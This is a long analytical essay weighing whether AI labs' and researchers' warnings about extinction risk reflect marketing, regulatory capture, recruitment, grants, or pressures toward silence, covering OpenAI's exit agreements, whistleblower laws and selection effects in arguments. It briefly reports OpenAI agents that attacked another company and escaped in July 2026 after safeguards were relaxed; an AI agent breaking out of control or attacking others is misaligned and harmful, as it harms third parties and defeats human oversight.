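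Noah Smith thinks such warnings would put customers off too. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners, with a 2 to 25 percent chance of something worse. Newport, who is scornful of the warnings, makes a similar comparison in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls the labs' version of this "doom trolling".

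Neither comparison fully refutes the advertising theory. A tendency to catch fire does not make a truck more useful, whereas the abilities that might make an AI system dangerous are largely those that make it useful. The Facebook case is closer, but there the buyers were not the supposed victims, so an advertiser could welcome a power over voters that voters feared. Extinction would kill the buyers too, so warning of it works as advertising only on buyers who privately discount the warning.

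### Calls to slow down

A lab's call for slower development is harder to explain as marketing than a simple claim that AI is dangerous, because slowing down would leave the lab with less to sell. Big Technology points out that politicians used the September warnings to demand hearings and pauses just when the labs needed fast growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that if this was marketing, it was "a massive failure".

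The labs may have less to lose than this suggests, because a firm that can't go faster loses little by asking everyone to slow down. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* argues that labs short of finance and data centres have their own reasons to want a slower pace, though it also credits them with some legitimate concern.

A company that calls for a slowdown loses even less if nobody is likely to agree. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company also told investors that its plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Trump rejected the slowdown almost immediately. Amodei's call would therefore have been a stronger sign of sincerity if Anthropic had been ready to act alone.

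If a lab gave up revenue while its competitors carried on, that would be strong evidence against the whole theory. OpenAI came closer to this in September when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests. Altman also ruled out a share sale in 2026, citing safety. But the sacrifice may be small. By October OpenAI was seeking commitments from investors again, and its president expected it to be ready for a listing in 2027.

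### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations, all of which he rejects. Fear of extinction could benefit the biggest labs by getting a law passed that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. For example, a law might require every developer to spend $50 million a year on tests and audits. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so it would spend roughly a seventh of one percent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

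In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) makes this case against Anthropic. Wilcox says that the company has lobbied to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, hired former Biden administration officials and cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it does not release, so free alternatives could force it to lower its prices. The point about chips is weaker, because export limits hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia but do not obviously keep American start-ups out of the market.

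Other critics fear rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column sceptical of the company's promises, Michael Hiltzik treats the regulation that the big AI firms propose as tantamount to self-regulation. The Atlantic's sources said something similar in 2023, when executives toured capitals asking for limited rules. A company might well want weak rules, since they can forestall stricter ones and let it say later that it had asked for regulation.

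These two versions of the theory predict different behaviour. A lab that wants to drive out small competitors should favour expensive obligations that apply to everyone, while a lab that wants to protect itself should favour voluntary commitments and oppose anything with penalties. If a lab supported strict, enforceable rules that bind only the largest developers, that would count against both versions. Critics who accept either kind of proposal as proof of capture, without saying which kind they expected, make their theory very hard to test.

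Those who reject this view usually reply that several founders voiced the worry about extinction before they had companies. Alexander traces Amodei's worry back to 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. So the founders are unlikely to have invented the danger to get favourable rules. But people can hold a belief sincerely for years and still prefer the remedies that suit them, so the founders' early worry does not show that any particular proposal is free of self-interest.

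Some of the people most worried about extinction accept part of this view. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, leaders of the Center for AI Safety, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both sides, takes the quarrel as evidence that each wants power over everyone else. The quarrel shows that a person can think a lab profits from talk of extinction and still think the risk is real.

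### Staff who want momentous work

Labs compete for a small number of very skilled people, many of whom could earn a great deal elsewhere. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* that doomsday arguments tempt labs because they help "recruit certain types of folks". An engineer who might find office software boring could be drawn to work that seems to affect humanity's survival. Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of exceptional men whose genius makes their inventions dangerous, and has come to believe it.

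A recruiting motive would lead labs to say both that the danger is enormous and that good people should come and build the technology anyway. Evidence against the theory would include a lab telling worried applicants to stay away, or warnings that drove out more talented people than they attracted. Resignations such as Coxon's show that the appeal can also drive people away, but counting them would settle little unless we also knew how many people joined for the same reasons.

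Recruits would have to believe the warnings, so recruitment is an odd motive for deceit. It better explains who ends up working at a lab. Suppose 10 percent of AI researchers are very worried about extinction, and that worried researchers are five times as likely as others to join a lab that presents itself as the responsible one. About 36 percent of its recruits would then be very worried, without anyone changing their mind or lying. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people we hear from are not chosen at random. An outsider who took the staff's opinions as a sample of expert opinion would overestimate how worried the field is.

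### Diversion from present harms

The argument in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) depends much less on what anyone believes. Lennard thinks speculating about the executives' minds is a waste of time, because talk of extinction is convenient for them whether or not they believe it. The September warnings came as Americans were turning against data centres and school districts were banning AI in classrooms. A politician who spends a hearing on superintelligence has less time for data centres or AI in schools.

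Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) quotes Seymour, in Italian, agreeing that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation. For example, employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before machines can do the work, and data centres already consume water and energy. Seymour also thinks the language of escape hides human decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July after people had connected them to powerful tools and relaxed their safeguards for a test. Describing this as machines breaking loose makes the systems sound more autonomous and draws attention away from whoever set up the test.

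Any firm facing lawsuits, protests or regulation over existing products would benefit if public debate moved to another subject. If the theory is right, warnings should therefore increase when such pressure rises, and the pressure should ease afterwards. Events in September fit the first prediction, but the following weeks do not fit the second very well. Politicians cited the warnings in their calls for pauses, and Khaleej Times described the midterm elections as a wave of victories for Democrats sceptical of data centres. Experiments on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces concern about another are a better guide than the events of a single autumn.

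Lennard sets motives aside. If the complaint is about the effects of the warnings, showing that Amodei is sincere does not answer it. But the complaint would then also apply to an unpaid professor who gave the same warning. Critics sometimes overlook that it therefore can't be evidence that lab executives are acting in bad faith.

### Careers and grants outside the labs

People who leave a lab to denounce it have different interests from the company's owners. Big Technology's list of podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups suggests that resigning can bring rewards. If those rewards drive the warnings, we would expect people to speak out when they have little left to lose, make stronger claims as their audience grows, and seldom announce that they have become less worried. It is hard to explain in this way why a whistleblower would give up more money than fame is likely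 to replace, and lab shares can be worth a great deal. Fame is also a poor explanation for why colleagues sign a letter when their names appear in the middle of a list of 1,300.

Researchers and campaigners who never worked at a lab get their money mainly from philanthropy. A charity that exists to prevent a catastrophe, or an academic group with a grant to study one, needs its funders to believe that the catastrophe is still possible. If someone in this field proved that AI would remain under human control, everyone would benefit, but that person's colleagues might lose their jobs.

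The grants on record vary greatly in size. Musk's early gift to the Future of Life Institute was $10 million. Wilcox points to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early backer of Anthropic, who helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows in newsrooms including the Guardian. A researcher who mainly wanted money would do better to join Anthropic, since even $500,000 is less than a tenth of what the company takes in per employee each year, which Mowshowitz puts at $6.6 million.

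But some of the labs' money may go to charity. Anthropic gives employees a special class of voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to give away, and those pledges have just become very valuable on the stock market. If part of this money goes to safety research, its recipients will have an interest both in the danger seeming grave and in Anthropic doing well. One would then expect them to be vocal about the risk and gentle with the company. However, the safety leaders who accused Anthropic in November were vocal about both the risk and the company.

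If grants were influencing the field's findings, it would never report good news. Evidence against that influence would include grant-funded researchers who published reassuring results and kept their funding, or a donor who cut spending because the problem had shrunk. Defenders of the field can fairly reply that cancer researchers depend on cancer in the same way, and nobody concludes from this that cancer isn't real. Donors who were already worried also paid to create much of the field, so the belief came before the money. But if one donor chose a hundred researchers partly because they shared the donor's fears, their agreement shouldn't be counted as a hundred independent opinions.

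### When a motive should change a listener's mind

The reply that a motive does not make a claim false works when listeners can examine the reasons for the claim. Seymour examines those reasons in part of the Jacobin essay. The argument for catastrophe, as Seymour presents it, depends on AI systems having goals that cause them to act, and Seymour thinks language models have no more goals of their own than a thermostat does. Whether that objection is right does not depend on who profits, so a reader who can judge it does not need to consider anyone's financial interests.

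The reply fails when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Most of the public is in this position, and even outside experts are when the question is how an unreleased model behaves.

Suppose such a listener initially sees a 5 percent chance that a lab's next system will be uncontrollable. If a warning is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, hearing one should raise the estimate to about 14 percent. If the hope of fame or a higher share price makes false alarms twice as common, the estimate should rise to only about 7 percent. Now suppose that giving a warning requires a personal sacrifice, and that an employee would give one 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 3 percent if it were not. Such warnings would be rarer, but hearing one should raise the estimate to about 34 percent.

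How much a warning counts as evidence depends largely on whether giving it benefits the speaker, which varies by speaker. A chief executive who calls AI immensely powerful just before a share sale may be risking very little. An employee who says the company should stop selling its best product is risking more. Even a sincere warning provides no evidence if the speaker's job or friends would have convinced them whether or not it was true.

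Listeners who discount warnings because they serve the speaker should discount reassurances for the same reason. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, is not worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Agreement between people with different interests is stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues, which is why Alexander puts such weight on surveys of academics. A critic can reply that lab staff want a higher share price, former staff want book deals, and academics want grants. Each motive is plausible for some people, but a critic who uses all of them explains away any warning, including those people would give if the danger were real. To avoid this, the critic would have to say in advance whose warning would be credible.

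Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the labs, which might be one answer. If outsiders could test unreleased models, the public would depend less on the companies' word. The evaluators' reports would be more useful if the labs could neither choose who does the evaluating nor decide what is published.

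## The view that incentives favour silence and reassurance

Until outside evaluators can work freely inside the labs, most of what the public learns about unreleased models must come from the labs' current and former employees. Many people concerned about AI existential risk think these insiders have far more reason to keep quiet than to speak, and that public debate therefore makes them seem less worried than they are.

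The argument is that if an employee's warning made AI safer, everyone would benefit, but only the employee would risk losing their job, shares and friendships. Reassurance carries little of this risk, since a company has no reason to punish someone for calling its products safe.

Selective silence can badly distort what outsiders hear. Suppose 100 people leave a lab and 40 of them are seriously worried. If three in four of the worried keep quiet while everyone else speaks, outsiders hear 10 warnings and 60 reassurances. They would conclude that 14 percent of those who left were worried, instead of 40 percent.

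### Salary and shares

Shares often make up most of a technology employee's pay, as Business Insider noted in its coverage of OpenAI. They usually vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. Someone granted $4 million in shares over four years who leaves after one year gives up $3 million. Employees normally keep their vested shares, but a warning that hurts the company also lowers the value of those shares.

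An employee who wants to warn the public therefore has a reason to wait. As one would expect, many warnings come from people who have already left. Steven Adler had left OpenAI when Fortune (2025) quoted him as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly leaving within the same week. But the most worried people are also the most likely to leave, whether or not they hold shares, so the pattern is weak evidence that money had kept them quiet.

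Departures also change the mix of opinion within a lab. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had lost nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left, described colleagues as "individually giving up". If worried employees leave first, a lab's staff will look calmer over time even if nobody has become less worried.

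### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement so that he could criticise the company later. He thought this would probably cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million.

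*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a May report in which Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreement's terms. People who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested shares. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back shares people had already earned was "egregious and unusual".

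The secrecy may have misled the public more than the ban on criticism did. If outsiders had known that former staff could not criticise OpenAI, they could have disregarded their silence. Instead, outsiders had some reason to think that former staff had no serious complaint.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, and that some departing employees had only a week to decide. Altman's signature was on a document from April 2023 that gave the company power over former employees' shares. This casts doubt on his claim that he didn't know, but doesn't disprove it, because chief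 executives sign many papers without reading them closely. In a leaked message carried by North County Cruisers, a site that reposted Piper's second report, OpenAI's chief strategy officer acknowledged that the clause dated from 2019.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. So Kokotajlo had risked his shares but did not lose them. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

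A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million in vested shares who sees a 5 percent chance of losing them for criticising the company faces an expected loss of $100,000. Few people would pay that much to post a complaint that most readers will ignore. Anthropic also drew criticism over non-disparagement agreements that departing employees could not disclose, though OpenAI's terms were considerably harsher.

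### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Kumar, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

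The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to stop punishing critics through their shares. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and the freedom to discuss risks in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that people should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

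Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, but none of the four current employees did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at a lab. The group is tiny and self-selected, but one would expect this pattern if people feared for their jobs.

### Dismissals and whistleblower law

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week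 later.

The company said it had fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. They replied that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also been warning colleagues about possible new AI designs that would be more capable but harder to understand or control.

Both accounts could be largely true. The people most worried about a secret design have the most reason to discuss it with outsiders, so a company that enforces secrecy evenly will still punish worried people more often. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers for a living and is not neutral, used the dismissals to argue against self-regulation in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).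 The remaining staff can't check OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals and may decide to be careful. Sayidali and colleagues make this point about an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denied.

American law gives limited protection to lab employees who raise concerns. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry lab staff come from conduct that is not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents and told a government agency. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

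California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, it forbids retaliation against covered employees who report critical risks and requires an anonymous reporting process. Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. That rule could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. But the law protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that internet-freedom advocates think lobbying left it too weak to protect whistleblowers.

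Other states have followed. An Illinois law with whistleblower protections takes effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Connecticut has adopted protections too, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes.

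There is still no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has broken no law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, think the bill already meets most requirements, but propose changes to its penalties, remedies and coverage. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating that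 bill when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December.

Even if Congress passes the act, it may do more to inform the government than to open up public debate. Senator Chuck Grassley's office presents it as a remedy for agreements that deter staff from taking concerns to the federal government, and an engineer who posts a p(doom) of 50 percent on X is not making that kind of disclosure.

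### Pressures that need no contract

Academics may worry about looking odd, even though they have no exit agreement to sign. This pressure features prominently in Bensinger's map of incentives. People can usually hold only a few strange opinions before colleagues stop taking them seriously. A young researcher with an unorthodox idea about computer vision may prefer to argue for that idea and keep quiet about AI risk.

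Krueger traces the pressure to the field's history. By 2012 several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving. They had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders asked, researchers were quick to call them ignorant. This pressure must have weakened since Hinton and Bengio said they were worried, though probably less in departments where no senior researcher has done the same.

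The subject is also hard to publish on. Krueger observes that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone. Researchers can study smaller questions, such as whether models deceive the people testing them, but readers may learn little from those papers about how worried their authors are.

Secrecy makes publication even harder inside the labs. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from a similar pilot. The companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, since rivals would want to see the designs, but it keeps some of the most relevant evidence out of public view.

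Researchers may also resist the argument because it implies that their own work is dangerous. If their income, status and sense of purpose all come from building AI, accepting it means leaving or staying with a bad conscience, and they can avoid that choice by rejecting it. Researchers who do this are sincere and would say the same in an anonymous survey. But discomfort can also lead people to accept the danger and decide that their own lab is the best hope of avoiding it, so it doesn't always favour reassurance.

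### When many people hide the same opinion

The economist Timur Kuran, who co-developed the idea of the availability cascade, coined the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that one does not privately hold because of social pressure. In his model, people weigh the discomfort of hiding what they think against the penalty for saying it. The penalty falls as more people speak, so each person has a threshold number of others who must speak first.

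For example, suppose ten researchers all privately fear extinction. The first will say so regardless. The second and third will each speak only after two others have, the fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first researcher speaks, and the other nine seem unconcerned.

Now suppose some small event, such as a friendly newspaper article, makes the second researcher willing to speak after one other person. That brings the total to two, which is enough for the third to speak, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken. An observer would see public concern rise from 10 to 100 percent, although nobody's opinion of the risk had changed. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part.

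The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, *Statement on AI Risk*, seems to have had a similar aim. It says it was intended to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who suspects that half the department is worried may stay quiet until that worry is openly acknowledged.

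Showing preference falsification at a lab would require comparing what the same people say publicly and privately. A list experiment could do this without asking anyone to reveal their own view. Half the staff would say how many of four harmless statements they agreed with, and the other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, that the lab should stop training new models. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.5, about half the staff would agree with the fifth statement. If only a tenth said so openly, many would be hiding their view. Private messages written before a public change of position would also be useful evidence.

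The existing evidence is much weaker. In 2024 four current OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 lab employees signed the letter calling for international safeguards. A cascade of people revealing views they already held could explain that growth, but so could two years of rapid progress in AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, who thought attitudes among acquaintances at the labs began to shift in June 2026, as models grew more persistent and did better in internal tests. That is only one person's impression, but it describes people changing their minds.

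OpenAI's 2024 reversal on non-disparagement agreements was a rough natural experiment, because it made criticism safer for former staff without telling them anything new about the risk from AI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, claims that the company had kept hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and notes that few had publicly confirmed their release. If hundreds had wanted to speak, one might have expected many statements, but the "Right to Warn" letter had only seven former OpenAI employees among its signatories. However, confidentiality terms still bound former staff, and some may not have trusted the company's promises.

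### Alarm from people who kept their jobs

One objection to this view is that lab staff now voice alarm about AI in public and keep working at the labs. On 12 September 2026, Hubinger wrote on X, "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier" (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). Hassabis was among the lab leaders who agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their companies.

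This is strong evidence that labs do not silence concern in general, but weaker evidence that anyone at a lab can speak freely, because elite researchers are the hardest to replace and Hubinger's post opened by agreeing with his chief executive. Staff who contradict their leaders would provide a better test. Some of the more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios in November wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely, and several thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The published accounts do not name them, but they were also describing unreleased models, so they may have feared punishment for leaking rather than for their opinions.

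Employees have some power. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that labs fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He thinks staff objections and outside criticism have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft federal law in Congress that includes whistleblower protection, although it would also override some state AI laws.

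Some labs also reward concern about AI risk. At a company whose stated purpose is to make a dangerous technology safe, an engineer who thinks fears of extinction are unfounded may keep quiet. Kuran's model also applies to that engineer. Hidden opinion could therefore make a lab's staff look more or less worried than they are, and the direction may differ between, say, Anthropic and Meta.

Alexander asserts that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or who never worked at one. He uses this to argue that warnings are not a corporate plot. The claim is also compatible with the view that employment suppresses warnings, since staff who are "no more likely" to warn could be much less likely to. Alexander gives no figures that would show whether they are.

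He does cite a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Most of them have probably never said so publicly, but that alone doesn't show falsification, since people keep most of their opinions to themselves, usually because nobody has asked.

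Claims about what people privately believe are hard to check. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying, when he resigned, that the "people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A former colleague is better placed than most to know, but people also tend to confide in those who already agree with them. If both calm statements and silence from lab employees are treated as signs of pressure, nothing an employee could say would count against the claim that they are privately alarmed. Critics who think lab staff exaggerate the danger have the same problem when they assume that everyone is calmer in private.

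## The view that long arguments filter out the unconvinced

A community's opinions can mislead outsiders even when everyone in it speaks freely, because people who find its arguments weak tend to leave. Those who stay know the arguments well and mostly believe them. An outsider might take their agreement as a sign that the arguments are good, since people who have studied a question usually know more about it.

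The economist Philip Trammell explained how that inference can fail in a blog post called "But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?". His examples were the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and the claim that Sikhism is true. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted Trammell at length in a LessWrong post of the same name and discussed what follows for beliefs about AI risk.

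### Five rounds of argument

In Trammell's model, people hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds. Someone who finds the first round compelling enough decides the claim deserves more time and tells an advocate what still seems wrong with it. The advocate answers with a second round, and so on. Anyone who finds a round too weak leaves. How compelling an argument seems to a listener is its true strength plus a random error. The errors average out to zero across all listeners, so the group as a whole is not biased in either direction, and nobody in the model is dishonest.

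Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round, 60 percent of those who hear each round accept it, and only those who accept it hear the next. About 130 people hear the fifth round and 78 accept it. A survey of the best informed would find that 60 percent believe the claim, although only 7.8 percent of the original 1,000 do. If the claim were true and its arguments somewhat better, each round might persuade 70 percent, and 168 people would accept the fifth.

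| Round | Hear it (60% accept) | Leave | Hear it (70% accept) | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 240 | 700 | 210 |
| 3 | 360 | 144 | 490 | 147 |
| 4 | 216 | 86 | 343 | 103 |
| 5 | 130 | 52 | 240 | 72 |
| Still there at the end | 78 | | 168 | |

The share of starters who finish differs between the false claim and the true one by a factor of about 2.2, while the share of fifth-round listeners who believe differs by a factor of about 1.2. Someone who could estimate these shares to within 25 percent of their true values could tell 8 percent from 17 percent, but not 60 from 70. But the second share, belief among the well informed, is much easier to observe. Anyone can see who is still posting on a forum, but nobody keeps a list of the people who read one essay, thought it was silly and stopped.

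Even an exact count of the people who started listening to the argument would help only someone who knew how persuasive a false claim would be, because a false claim with gifted advocates might also persuade 70 percent of listeners per round.

A weak argument can also gain a following if enough people hear it. If 40 percent of readers continued after each round, only 10 in 1,000 would finish. A million readers would still yield about 10,000 believers, easily enough to support a forum, several non-profits and an annual conference.

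The random errors also affect how much each person should trust their own impression. If the errors follow a bell curve and 60 percent of people accept a round, those who accept it overrate the argument by an average of about 0.64 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's impressions vary. Those who leave underrate it by an average of about 0.97. A believer who has accepted five rounds has probably been a bit too generous several times, while someone who left after the first was probably too harsh once. Neither can tell by introspection, because each has only one impression of each argument.

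### Why every objection looks wrong

In the example, 922 of 1,000 people end up rejecting the claim, but they leave in different rounds. Each of them objects to that round's step, which 60 percent of the people who heard it accept. Believers can therefore truthfully say that most people who have considered any given objection reject it, even though sceptics outnumber believers by almost twelve to one.

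This problem is worse when an argument is longer and each step is more plausible. If a case has twenty steps and 90 percent of the listeners who reach each step accept it, about 12 percent will reach the end. Nine in ten people who have considered any one sceptic's objection think it is wrong, yet 88 percent of all the listeners are sceptics. Trammell describes the believers' position as "extremely secure-feeling".

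Sceptics disagree about which step of the argument is wrong. One may think that AI will never surpass people, another that it will but won't have goals of its own. A third may expect it to have goals but think people can always switch it off. They could all be right to reject the conclusion even if most of them had picked the wrong step. If twenty steps each had an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be only 12 percent. To people who are concerned about AI, the disagreement can still look like a search for excuses, since each sceptic grants points that the others deny.

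The model assumes that every step in the argument is necessary, so it fits some versions of the case for extinction better than others. Many people who worry about extinction think there are several routes to catastrophe, and that blocking one would not make the world safe. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, doubted that people leave over a single step. Steiner suggested that they engage with all the arguments to different degrees and eventually get fed up with the whole subject, but thought this made little difference to the result. However, a person who is fed up with the whole subject may have no particular objection for believers to answer.

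### Weak and abrasive openings

Another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, pointed out that a movement with worse arguments at an early stage will probably face less criticism at later stages. 1a3orn compared this to the email scam in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for an advance fee. The absurdity of the story helps the scammer, because people who would eventually have seen through it never reply, so they don't waste the scammer's time.

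In the table's example, if the first round persuaded only 200 of the 1,000 listeners instead of 600, and each later round still persuaded 60 percent of the remaining listeners, the number who left in rounds two to five would fall from 522 to 174. Two-thirds of the potential critics of the later steps would therefore never hear them.

In the scam, people who believe the opening are also easier to persuade later. If 80 percent of those remaining accepted each later round, 82 of the 200 would finish, slightly more than the original 78, and only 118 would leave. The bad opening would produce a few more believers and less than a quarter as many well-informed critics.

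1a3orn thought that rude leaders could benefit in the same way. Fewer people bother to read someone unpleasant, and the leader can then boast that nobody has refuted the argument. Noosphere89 took this as a practical reason for politeness. Neither accused LessWrong of running a scam. Noosphere89 had assumed that people there were sincerely looking for the truth, and 1a3orn replied that nobody has to intend the effect, because belief systems with this structure survive better than others.

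Their exchange does not show that the case for AI extinction risk has an unusually unconvincing opening. Showing that would require comparing it with other long arguments to see whether more people give up early and fewer criticise the later steps. Some people concerned about the risk have also tried to make the opening easier to accept. The 2023 extinction statement was a single sentence, and its signatories included people who would probably never have read a long LessWrong post.

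### Judging the critics directly

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, objected that this approach focuses on whom to defer to instead of what critics say. Arnold had held back for a while from accepting the arguments about AI risk because they were complicated, and a clever person might have made a false conclusion sound convincing. Over about four years, Arnold read replies by critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and found that the critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points. This made Arnold take their opinions less seriously.

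Arnold has since found critics who address most of the real points. None persuaded Arnold that AI isn't extremely risky, though some offered ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it.

This answers the simplest version of the worry well, which treats believers' familiarity with the arguments as the only evidence. Arnold was also undecided for much of this time and so was better placed to judge than someone defending a settled view. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for an idea, but thought selection effects were so strong and so hard to remove that arguments could provide only limited evidence.

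Critics may also argue badly against an idea whether it is true or false. Under another LessWrong post, *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, a commenter wrote that thoughtful people often have bad opinions about something new to them, and that even people relying on a good instinct they can't explain will seem to have bad opinions. Someone replied that critics will, by default, give very bad criticisms of an idea whatever its quality.

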